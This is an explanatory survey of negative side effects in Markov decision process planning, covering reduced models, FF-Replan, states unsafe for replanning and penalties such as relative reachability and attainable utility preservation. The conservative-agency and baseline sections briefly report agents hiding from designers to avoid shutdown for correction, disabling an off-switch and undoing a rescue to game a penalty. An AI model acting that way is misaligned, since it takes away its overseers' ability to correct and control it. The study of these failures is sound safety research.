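# Negative side effects of planning agents in Markov decision processes: which states are unsafe for replanning, and how planners avoid them

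## How agents plan in Markov decision processes, and why they replan

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding actions that will take an agent to its goal. The agent may be a delivery robot, a self-driving car or a program that decides when to charge an electric vehicle. Its actions do not always turn out as intended, because wheels slip and car owners come back early, and planning for everything that could happen takes a great deal of computation. Engineers therefore often give the agent a simplified model of its world. The agent follows a plan based on that model, and when it reaches a situation the plan does not cover, it stops and computes a new one, which is called replanning. Replanning takes time, and the agent may have to stop in the middle of a road while it does so. In *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*,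 Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019) proposed treating replanning in such places as a negative side effect, meaning an undesired effect of the agent's behaviour in addition to the intended effects.

### States, actions and policies

The usual model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the cost $C(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the probability $T(s,a,s')$ that this action leads to state $s'$. The states that an action may lead to are called its outcomes. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

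A stochastic shortest path problem (SSP) is an MDP with a start state and one or more goal states. Every action has a positive cost until the agent reaches a goal, where it stays at no further cost. The agent aims to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost, which is the average total cost over many runs.

An action can have several outcomes, so the agent needs a policy rather than a fixed list of steps. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state it covers. If the agent always starts in the same state, the policy only needs to cover the states the agent can reach by following it.

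Planners compare policies by means of a value function. The value $V^*(s)$ is the expected cost of reaching a goal from state $s$ under the best policy. It is zero at a goal, and everywhere else it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \min_a \Big[\, C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The bracket adds the cost of taking action $a$ now to the average cost of what remains afterwards, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The minimum is the smallest such sum over all actions. Each value depends on other values, so a planner usually cannot compute them all in one pass. Value iteration, the textbook method, starts from any guess and repeatedly recomputes the right-hand side for every state until the values converge. The best policy takes, in each state, the action that attains the minimum.

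A policy is proper if it reaches a goal with probability 1. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, give the two conditions that researchers normally impose on a stochastic shortest path (SSP) problem. Some policy must be proper from every state, and any policy that might fail to reach a goal from a state must have infinite cost there. The first condition rules out dead ends, which are states from which no policy can reach a goal. Many real problems violate this condition, since an aeroplane can crash in a storm and a robot can fall down a staircase. Dead ends also break value iteration, because the computed cost of a dead end grows with every sweep without converging.

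Kolobov and colleagues show that if the agent can avoid every dead end from its start state, a search from that state can still find the best policy. Otherwise, the designer has to decide how to penalise failure. A finite penalty suits someone flying to a concert at the last minute, who may sensibly book a cheap flight with a risky connection because they would lose only the price of the ticket. For climbers on Everest, no finite penalty seems right, so the planner should first maximise the probability of success and only then compare costs. Pineda and Zilberstein (2014), in *Planning Under Uncertainty Using Reduced Models*, implement the finite penalty as a "give up" action, available in every state at a very high fixed cost, so that a proper policy always exists.

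### Why planners leave outcomes out

The time needed to solve an SSP grows polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features used to describe them. Designers normally describe a state by features such as location or battery level, and researchers call a state described this way a factored state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) uses the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and mail. The robot's location and the tidiness of the lab take five values each. Four yes-or-no features record whether mail is waiting, whether the robot has mail, whether someone has asked for coffee and whether the robot has coffee. Together these give 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states. With $M$ yes-or-no features there are $2^M$ states, so ten features give 1,024 and thirty give more than a billion. Richard Bellman called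 this the "curse of dimensionality", a phrase that *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier, Brafman and Geib, 1998) applies to planning.

Heuristic search algorithms begin at the start state and use optimistic estimates of the remaining cost to examine only states that a promising policy might reach. Pineda and Zilberstein (2019) point out in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* that the running time of these algorithms depends heavily on how many states are reachable. A planner can therefore save time by deleting some outcomes of actions, which also removes any state that the agent could reach only through them.

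The result is a reduced model. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein define it as having the same states, actions, costs, start and goals as the full model, but a transition function $T$ that keeps a subset of each action's outcomes in each state. The remaining probabilities no longer add up to one, so the modeller usually divides each by their sum. For example, in Boxworld, a delivery problem from the 2004 planning competition, a truck reaches the intended city with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends up in one of three wrong cities, each with probability 1/15. A reduced model that keeps the intended city and one wrong city gives them probabilities of about 0.92 and 0.08.

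If the model keeps only one outcome per action, that outcome's rescaled probability is 1, so the problem becomes deterministic and a fast deterministic planner can solve it. This extreme case is called a determinization. The most-likely-outcome version keeps each action's most probable outcome.

How well a determinization works depends heavily on which outcome it keeps. Pineda and Zilberstein tested two determinizations on ten versions of a problem in which a car crosses a triangular road map, may get a flat tyre on any move, and can find spares only in some places. With the determinization that kept the flat tyre, the car reached its goal in 100 trials on every version. With the one that kept the intact tyre, it reached its goal in 60, 15, 4 and 2 trials on the first four versions, and in none on the last six.

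### FF-Replan and the 2004 competition

Determinization owes its popularity to a contest. The first international competition in probabilistic planning, which Younes, Littman and colleagues describe, took place in 2004 with twenty problems and ten planners from seven teams. Most of the entries solved MDPs. The overall winner, FF-Replan, threw the probabilities away. Yoon, Fern and Givan, in *FF-Replan*, set out how it works:

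1. Before the run, replace each action by a deterministic one that has only its most probable outcome.
2. Pass the result to FF, an existing planner for deterministic problems, which returns a sequence of actions leading to the goal.
3. Carry out the sequence for as long as each action leads where the simplified model predicted.
4. On reaching an unexpected state, run FF again from there, and continue in this way until the goal.

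Yoon and colleagues acknowledged the "strawman nature" of their own method and hoped that others would soon surpass it. A later version used an all-outcomes determinization, which turns every outcome into a separate action that the planner can choose as though the outcome were certain. This version takes an action only if some sequence starting with that action has a non-zero chance of success, but it does not account for how small that chance is. It was not an official entry in the 2006 competition, but it did better than the winner on the competition's problems.

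FF-Replan's 2004 victory may not show that replanning works well in general, because fourteen of the twenty problems came from Boxworld and Blocksworld, where mishaps are easy to fix. In Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, a block that slips falls on the table, and the planner picks it up again. Younes and colleagues found that FF-Replan did worse than most of its rivals on the other six problems. One of these was Tireworld, in which a car gets a flat tyre with probability 0.15 on each move. If it has no spare, it is stuck for good, and replanning cannot help. The shortest route takes nine moves. A planner that ignores flat tyres has no reason to collect spares, so it takes that route and arrives with probability 0.85⁹, or about 0.23. The best strategy picks up spares on the way and succeeds with a probability of just over 0.57. In the competition, FF-Replan succeeded in 7 runs out of 30,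 which almost exactly matches the calculated probability for the shortest route.

The method of simplifying, acting and replanning became popular all the same. It is fast, needs no special methods for handling probabilities, and works well when mishaps are easy to undo. Researchers have since refined it in many ways, including with reduced models that account for a limited number of unexpected outcomes. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (Arief, Akarma and Irfan, 2026) still calls replanning with a determinized model "a strong practical baseline", although in the paper's simulated warehouse it led to seventeen times as many contacts with moving obstacles during learning as the paper's own method did. *POrTAL* (Conway, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) uses FF-Replan both as a baseline and as a component of its own method. In its example, a robot is looking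 for a cup that is on a desk with probability 0.8 and near the kitchen with probability 0.2. FF-Replan sends the robot past the kitchen to the desk, then back to the kitchen if the cup is not there.

### The assumption that the agent can stop anywhere

In an SSP, the state changes only when the agent acts, and the cost function leaves out the time the agent spends computing. The format of the competition made this omission easy to overlook, because the server sent the planner a state and then waited for an action. The planner had fifteen minutes for the thirty runs of each problem, but within that limit the simulated world did not change while it computed. Computation time can be considerable. In the 2006 tests by Yoon and colleagues, the all-outcomes version took an average of 0.05 seconds per successful run in Tireworld and 75 seconds in Blocksworld.

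Outside a simulator, the world can change before an agent carries out its plan. Thomas, Shimony and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World*, describe a food delivery robot that can take a ten-minute road or a twenty-minute road, where a freight train blocks the faster road from 3:20 to 3:40. The faster road is the right choice at 3:15 but the slower one is better at 3:25, so a plan can go out of date while the robot waits to set off. In their experiments on route-finding among moving obstacles, agents that relied on replanning often failed on the difficult problems.

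Earlier tutorial slides by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux, *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, list safety among the drawbacks of replanning, along with processing power, lost opportunities and dead ends. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein write that the reduced-model methods before theirs "assume that the agent can replan in any state".

### A robot on the pavement

The main example is a robot travelling on a pavement beside a street. It slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. If its model leaves out sliding, its plan has no action for being in the street, so after a slide it has to work out a new plan in traffic.

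A small MDP illustrates the mechanism. A robot starts at a corner and passes a lamp-post on its way to a door. Each of the two stretches costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. If the robot slides off the pavement, it can return only by a ramp at the corner, and getting there costs 20. The layout and costs are illustrative, but the slide probabilities come from Saisubramanian and Zilberstein and are applied here to each stretch.

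| State | Action | Cost | Outcomes in the full model | Outcome in the determinization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner (start) | Fast | 1 | Lamp-post 0.9, street 0.1 | Lamp-post |
| Corner (start) | Slow | 2 | Lamp-post 0.98, street 0.02 | Lamp-post |
| Lamp-post | Fast | 1 | Door 0.9, street 0.1 | Door |
| Lamp-post | Slow | 2 | Door 0.98, street 0.02 | Door |
| Street | Return to ramp | 20 | Corner 1 | Corner |

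Solving the Bellman equation for the full model gives a value of 4.95 at the corner, 2.50 at the lamp-post and 24.95 in the street. The best policy is to go slowly on both stretches. At the lamp-post, for instance, the expected cost is 2 + 0.02 × 24.95 = 2.50 for going slowly and 1 + 0.1 × 24.95 = 3.50 for going fast. The policy also specifies an action for the street, so a robot that slides into it can head for the ramp at once.

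The most-likely-outcome determinization leaves out slides, so both speeds lead to the same place with certainty, and high speed has the lower cost. The planner therefore chooses high speed twice and predicts a total cost of 2. Under that plan, the chance of a slide before the door is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, compared with about 0.04 under the slow policy. The simplification therefore leaves the robot without an action in the street and also makes it nearly five times as likely to end up there.

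If the robot slides, it has to stop and replan, because its plan covers only the corner and the lamp-post. The street is not a dead end, so the planner soon finds the way back to the ramp. It then picks high speed again, and the robot eventually reaches the door at an average cost of 7.04, compared with 4.95 for the best policy. On a problem this small, the designer could compute an action for every state in advance. Arief and colleagues do this on a warehouse map with 266 states, and their robot can carry on after a slip without replanning. Thirty yes-or-no features would give about a billion states, and the reduced model is meant to avoid that much computation.

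Even the figure of 7.04 is too favorable to the replanning robot, because it includes the trip back to the ramp but not the time the robot stands in the street while the planner runs.

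## Deciding what counts as a negative side effect

Researchers define negative side effects differently. Some include any change that the task did not require, others include only changes that reduce what the agent can do later, and Saisubramanian and Zilberstein include a pause to compute. The choice of definition matters because a planner can avoid only the effects that its definition covers.

A hypothetical example helps compare the definitions. A robot has to cross a room to turn off a switch, and it can take three routes. The shortest crosses a pale carpet, which the robot's wheels would dirty. Another passes a vase, which the robot would knock over and break. The longest goes through a side door that the user keeps closed, though the robot can open it and close it again afterward.

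### Harms that the objective leaves out

Much of the later work starts from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). In its example, a robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its objective gives the vase no value. An objective that covers one part of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so the agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but cannot list every other harm the robot might do, such as short-circuiting a socket or damaging a wall.

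Amodei and colleagues give no formal test for a side effect. They expect unplanned changes to be harmful on average, because the current state of the world may already reflect what people want. They treat avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harm to other people's interests, and note that nobody needs to prevent an effect that everyone likes. On this view, the dirty carpet and the broken vase are negative side effects, but the open door is one only if someone minds it.

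"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalising an agent for having the power to do harm. A cleaning robot should perhaps not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. One candidate measure of this power is empowerment, which is how much information an agent's actions can carry about its future state. Empowerment is a poor guide to harm, since a button that cuts the power to a million houses adds only one bit. Penalising it could even lead a robot to destroy a vase in order to lose the option of breaking it.

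### Undesired effects beyond the intended ones

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, keep to the everyday sense of undesired effects in addition to the intended ones, and apply it to agents operating in the open world. They set aside system failures and the results of deliberate attacks. They then classify side effects by seven properties:

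| Property | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A self-driving car that splashes pedestrians does significant harm; one that misses a construction worker's hand signals is safety-critical |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Someone can repaint a marked wall, but nobody can undo the breaking of a vase |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Splashing is unavoidable if every road to the destination has puddles |
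| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot that pushes a box often dirties rugs if rugs cover most of the floor |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A robot that slips may or may not scratch the wall |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot may or may not have sensors that detect the scratch |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | Splashing pedestrians does not stop the car from arriving |

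In the room, the carpet stain is reversible if someone can clean it, even though the robot cannot. Both the stain and the broken vase are avoidable if the robot can use the side door. If the user locks that door, one of the two becomes unavoidable, and the user has to weigh the harm against the task.

Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish between observing an effect and recognising it as harmful. A robot may detect the scratch it has made on a wall and still make another, because it has no information that people mind. They add that side effects can occur even when the objective is sound. Self-driving cars in Boston followed a sensible rule against running into obstacles, so they stopped when gulls stood in the street. Their developers later added the missing knowledge that the cars could edge forward until the birds moved.

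For someone building a planner, this definition is weak because "undesired" does not specify which effects the user would object to. The definitions below replace that word with criteria a program can check.

### Changes that nobody has approved

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise give the broadest definition in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*. They count any change in the real world that a plan causes and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe as a side effect, whether or not it is harmful. This includes the open door and even the charge the robot uses up, so to find the negative cases they propose checking whether the change compromises the agency or well-being of others. In their example, a truck leaks oil on its way to a factory and blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. By that test, opening the side door is harmless unless it gets in somebody's way.

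Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, use the user's permission to decide what counts as a negative side effect. Their agent knows that it may change some features (free) and must not change others (locked), but it doesn't know whether it may change the rest (unknown). It treats unknown features as locked until the user tells it otherwise. The request to turn off the switch implies that the robot may change the switch and its own position. Nobody has mentioned the carpet, the vase or the door, so this rule excludes all three routes.

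The rule forbids even opening the door and closing it again, because the agent may not enter any state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest a milder category, "revertible" features, which the agent may change if it restores them before the episode ends. Whether a plan is acceptable then depends on when the episode ends, and closing the door may not help if the cat has already escaped.

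### Changes that reduce what the agent can still do

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted a measure that works without a list of permitted changes. They judge a change by the states that the agent can no longer reach afterwards. Banning all irreversible changes would be too strict, because some tasks require them, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. They therefore use a penalty, which a large reward for making the omelette can outweigh, but which is too large for the agent to break a vase just to take a slightly shorter path.

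Their agent maximises rewards instead of minimising costs. At each step it receives the task reward minus $\beta \cdot d(s;b)$, where $s$ is the current state, $b$ is a baseline state used for comparison, $d$ measures how far the two differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. To define $d$, they first define how reachable a state $y$ is from a state $x$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

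Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. If the discount factor $\gamma_r$ is 1, $R$ is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach $y$. If $\gamma_r$ is below 1, states that take longer to reach get lower values. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s;b) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(b;x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big)$$

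If we ignore the switch and the robot's position, the example room has eight states, because the carpet can be clean or dirty, the vase whole or broken, and the door closed or open. The robot can reach all eight from the untouched room. Once it has dirtied the carpet, it can reach only the four states with a dirty carpet, so with $\gamma_r = 1$ the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. The penalty for breaking the vase is also 0.5, and the penalty for doing both is 0.75. Opening the door has no penalty, because the robot can close it again. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.99 and each change takes one step, the penalty for opening the door is about 0.005, because every state with a closed door is now one step further away.

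A simpler measure is the unreachability of the baseline state, $1 - R(s;b)$. With $\gamma_r = 1$, this reaches its maximum of 1 once the carpet is dirty, so also breaking the vase does not increase it. Krakovna and colleagues saw this failure in a test where an agent had to push a box out of its way. With the unreachability penalty, the agent took the shortest route and left the box stuck in a corner, whereas with relative reachability it took a slightly longer route and pushed the box somewhere it could still be moved.

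Relative reachability gives the carpet and the vase the same score even if the user cares far more about one of them. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states to correct this. They also consider the exact calculation impractical beyond small grid worlds because it compares every pair of states.

### Changes in the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals where relative reachability looks at states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$ besides its task reward $R$. Let $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward the agent could collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

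$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\, Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \,\big|$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_{i} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

The division makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose the robot has two auxiliary goals, with a discount factor of 0.9. One gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the vase whole, and the other gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the door open. If the robot does nothing for one step, it can still collect 10 from the vase goal and 9 from the door goal, a total of 19. Breaking the vase reduces the reward available from the vase goal from 10 to 0, so the penalty, which is the change divided by this total, is 10/19, or about 0.53. Opening the door raises the reward available from the door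 goal from 9 to 10, for a penalty of 1/19, or about 0.05. Dirtying the carpet has no penalty, because neither goal depends on the carpet.

The result therefore depends on the auxiliary goals, but the designer may not have to choose them carefully. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough in their grid worlds. Their explanation is that an action that ruins one possible goal tends to ruin many. The weight $\lambda$ needs more care. When it was above 1, the agent never finished by reaching its goal, because ending the episode would also end its ability to pursue anything else. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a statistical method that adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent runs and bounds the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

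Penalising an agent for gaining abilities, as when the robot opens the door, can discourage it from avoiding correction. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that expects its designers to shut it down for correction. Hiding from them would increase its ability to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also keep the agent from making desirable changes.

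### Choosing a baseline

Relative reachability and attainable utility both compare the agent's situation with a baseline, and a poorly chosen baseline can cause harm. The simplest baseline is the starting state. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent with this baseline would resist every change, including natural processes and other people's actions. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, both measures led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because the customer would otherwise eat it and make the starting state unreachable.

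An inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. Under this baseline, the agent has no reason to interfere with the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But it creates a different problem, called offsetting. In another test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase was a lasting deviation from the baseline. With many versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

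Stepwise inaction avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once, when it moves the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed harm, such as a vase falling off a conveyor belt two steps after the agent places it there, the method also simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on.

The baseline can matter as much as the measure. The version of attainable utility preservation that planned with a perfect model and the stepwise baseline gave the best outcome in all five grid worlds. Turner and colleagues ran relative reachability with an inaction baseline and a penalty on losses alone, and it failed in two of the worlds. The agent disabled its off-switch in one and undid its rescue of a vase in the other. They expect relative reachability would also have passed with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on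 gains as well as losses.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use a no-agent baseline to grade severity. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves people worse off than if nobody had deployed it, which makes the result detrimental but hardly catastrophic. To measure degree, they add a second reference point, the value $V^{\perp}$ of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. If $V^{\varnothing}$ is the value without the agent, a performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic when

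$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\varnothing}$$

In the grid-world example, $V^{\varnothing}$ is about 7.8 and $V^{\perp}$ is 0, so a value of 3.9 or less is at least 0.5-catastrophic. The scale applies to the average performance a designer can expect before deployment. It would help compare two robot designs, but not rank individual side effects such as a stain and a pause in traffic.

### Harms that depend on the whole run

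All the measures so far assess a state or a single action, but some harms depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the robot starts with clean wheels and has to cross both the carpet and a puddle in the hall. It leaves a stain if it crosses the puddle first, but not if it crosses the carpet first. If its states do not record whether the wheels are wet, no single state or action distinguishes the two runs.

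*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues) defines side effects over complete trajectories, the full sequences of states and actions in a run. It divides trajectories into categories, one of which stands for no side effect. A trajectory that fits several categories generally goes into the most severe. In one example, a car causes a mild side effect if it spends more than a quarter of its trip driving fast through puddles with no pedestrians nearby, and a severe one if it does so near pedestrians. This definition can represent a user who tolerates occasional splashing but objects when it is frequent.

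A designer could instead add the missing history to the state, such as whether the wheels are wet, but Srivastava and colleagues note that the larger problem may become too hard to solve. They have the agent learn the categories from examples of past runs.

### Replanning as a side effect of the reduced model

The 2019 definition by Saisubramanian and Zilberstein is much narrower. Let $M'$ be a reduced model, let $\theta'(s,a)$ be the outcomes it keeps for action $a$ in state $s$, and let $D(s')$ be true if computing a new plan in state $s'$ is risky. The negative side effects of planning with $M'$ are then the set

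$$\text{NSE}(M') = \{\, s' \mid T(s,a,s') > 0 \;\wedge\; D(s') = \text{true} \;\wedge\; s' \notin \theta'(s,a) \,\}$$

A state belongs to this set if a person has marked it as risky for deliberation and some action can actually lead to it, but the reduced model omits it from that action's outcomes. For the robot on the pavement, the set contains the street under the most-likely-outcome determinization. Under the full model, the robot may still slide into the street, but the set is empty because the robot would have an action ready there. The definition covers states that are unsafe for replanning, which may be safe to visit.

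The set includes states that the agent could enter without a plan, even if its chosen policy never leads there. In their experiments, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein count the risky states that the agent encounters without an action to execute. This count is more useful for judging a planner because it reflects how often the agent encounters such states as well as which outcomes the model lacks.

The same situation would arise in the example room if the side door stuck one time in ten, leaving the robot halfway through, but always opened fully in the reduced model. If the user has marked the doorway as a bad place to stop because other people need to get through, the stuck position belongs to $\text{NSE}(M')$. The table compares the definitions on the robot's pause in the doorway and on the three changes to the room. It uses stepwise inaction for the two numerical measures, $\gamma_r = 1$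 for reachability, and the two auxiliary goals described above. Its entries are for a user who does not mind the robot opening a door if it closes it again, and who tolerates one blocked doorway per run but not several.

| Definition | Carpet dirtied | Vase broken | Door opened, then closed | Pause in the doorway to replan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undesired effect beyond the intended ones | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if it bothers someone |
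| Change to a feature the user has not permitted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attainable utility preservation | 0 | 0.53 | 0.05 for each movement | 0 |
| Category of the whole run | Yes | Yes | No | Only if repeated |
| $\text{NSE}(M')$ | No | No | No | Yes |

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein classify unsafe replanning as irreversible, fully observable and avoidable, with a severity that varies by state. It is observable because the agent can detect when it has no action for its current state, and avoidable because planning with the full model prevents it, though this takes a lot of computation. "Irreversible" describes the harm that pausing to replan may cause better than it describes the pause itself. A collision would do permanent damage, but if the robot replans in the street and no car comes, there is nothing to undo.

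### Whether a pause changes the world

A critic could object that unsafe replanning is a fault in the agent's computation and that "side effect" should refer only to changes to the world. Amodei and colleagues give this objection some support, because they attribute side effects to a wrong objective, a problem that would remain even with perfect learning and unlimited data. They put harm from an insufficiently expressive model in a separate group, where the objective is correct. A reduced model that leaves out slides seems to belong in that group. The definition by Klassen and colleagues also requires that executing the plan cause the change, and a robot that is replanning has stopped executing its plan.

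The best reply is that stopping has physical effects. A robot that stops in a street makes drivers brake or swerve, and one that stops in a doorway keeps people from leaving. Amodei and colleagues themselves observe that suddenly ceasing to act may be "anything but passive", such as when a robot is carrying a heavy box. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point about a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The cars that gulls brought to a halt in Boston are also an accepted example of a side effect, even though the cars only stopped.

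Pausing to replan looks harmless in a stochastic shortest path problem only because the problem leaves out the time spent computing. If a designer modelled waiting as an action with its own outcomes, those outcomes would include a braking car or a collision, and the objective would have to penalize them. In this respect, unsafe replanning resembles the cases in which an objective omits something people care about.

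The reply works, but it also shows that $\text{NSE}(M')$ is only a proxy for harm, which comes from standing still in a bad place, not from computing. A robot that could keep moving while it computed, or finish computing within a few milliseconds, might do no harm in a state that the definition still includes.

The objection also shows a practical problem with the stepwise inaction baseline. This baseline compares each action with doing nothing, and a robot that is replanning does nothing, so its penalty is zero however long it stands in traffic. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation would therefore miss the problem if used with this baseline. A better baseline here would be a policy known to be safe, such as heading straight for the ramp. Amodei and colleagues suggested replacing inaction with such a policy. Krakovna and colleagues suggested following the road, but added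 that this kind of baseline is hard to define for every task.

### What the agent knows beforehand

In most work on side effects, the agent doesn't know something about the harm. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), a robot pushes a box over a rug and dirties it, unaware of the side effect or its penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues write that such gaps are common because designers find it hard to predict side effects, agents often work in places unlike those where developers tested them, and preferences vary between people and cultures. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers studying agents built on language models have mostly looked for unrequested changes when evaluating a finished agent. One of the tests it describes replaces the agent's real tools with simulated ones, so that risky actions have no consequences.

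Zhang and colleagues give their agent a complete model of how the world works. It can predict that its wheels will dirty the carpet, but it does not know whether the user would mind.

When an agent plans with a reduced model, the full model still includes the slide into the street and its probability, and the user has supplied the features that make a state risky. The reduced model omits the danger only because the designer removed that outcome to save time, so the agent does not need to cause the harm to discover it. The designer can restore the missing outcomes where they matter, provided that someone has correctly marked the states in which the agent should not stop.

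## Deciding which states are unsafe for replanning

To keep the important outcomes in the reduced model, a designer has to know where it would be dangerous for the agent to stop and replan. The danger may be that the world changes while the agent computes, that no plan can succeed from the current state, or that a deadline passes before the plan is ready. Some of these dangers call for labeling the state unsafe for replanning, and others call for keeping the agent out of it altogether.

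### Why stopping to plan can do harm

Besides the robot in the street, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein mention a self-driving car that misses a turn and replans in the middle of an intersection. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before going on. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and a spike in requests created a backlog. The delayed cars added to the congestion. Mijares Torres's *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended the service until Sunday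 evening, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). These cars were waiting for confirmation rather than replanning, but they blocked traffic in the same way.

An agent that keeps moving while it computes is also at risk, because its decision may be out of date when it takes effect. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on six types of video game, where the last command stays in force until the model answers. In one game of Snake, a left turn was safe when the model observed the board. But the model took 824 milliseconds to answer and the game advanced every 667, so the snake moved down a square before it turned and hit a fatal obstacle. When the games paused for each answer, GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per answer, beat a faster model called Jev in five of the six games.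 When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

How much a pause matters depends on how fast the planner is relative to the world. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) made games advance each time a language model had produced a set number of tokens (word fragments). An agent trained in games that waited for it lost at least 97% of its reward when the interval shrank from 400 tokens to 50. With a long enough interval, a running game is no different from one that waits. Whether a state is unsafe for replanning therefore depends on the planner as well as the state.

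Sometimes the agent reaches a state that is already a dead end. A racing car, for example, may be going too fast to avoid the wall ahead, and then neither a new plan nor a ready-made action will prevent the crash.

A deadline can make a pause harmful even if nothing near the agent moves. In *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks*, Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024) study problems in which the first action is due before the planner can finish a plan, and let the agent start acting while it is still planning. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023) considers a planner with two options that both expire in six minutes. If it divides its effort between them, it may finish neither plan, so it should spend almost all the remaining time on one.

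### Unsafe for replanning and unsafe to visit

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein want the agent to replan only in states that the user has approved for replanning, though it may pass through others, such as the street. Zhang and colleagues instead ask the user which features the agent may change, and do not let it enter any state in which another feature has changed, such as a room with a broken vase.

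The difference shows up in the constraint each label puts on a policy $\pi$. If $U$ is the set of states that are unsafe to visit, the policy must satisfy

$$\Pr(\text{agent enters } s \mid \pi) = 0 \quad \text{for every } s \in U,$$

where the probability comes from the full model. If instead $D(s)$ marks states that are unsafe for replanning, the policy must satisfy

$$D(s) = \text{true} \;\text{ and }\; \Pr(\text{agent enters } s \mid \pi) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi \text{ gives an action in } s.$$

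If the street is unsafe to visit, no acceptable policy takes the robot past the lamp-post to the door, because the robot might slide into the street at either speed. If the street is unsafe only for replanning, the best policy, which is to go slowly on both stretches, is acceptable because it includes an action for the street.

The same is true of a much worse policy. The robot can go fast on both stretches, which makes a slide nearly five times as likely, as long as it plans to head for the ramp afterwards. The replanning label ensures that the robot has a plan for being in the street, but only the cost of entering the street discourages it from sliding there. A designer who wants slides to be rare has to raise that cost or limit the probability of a slide.

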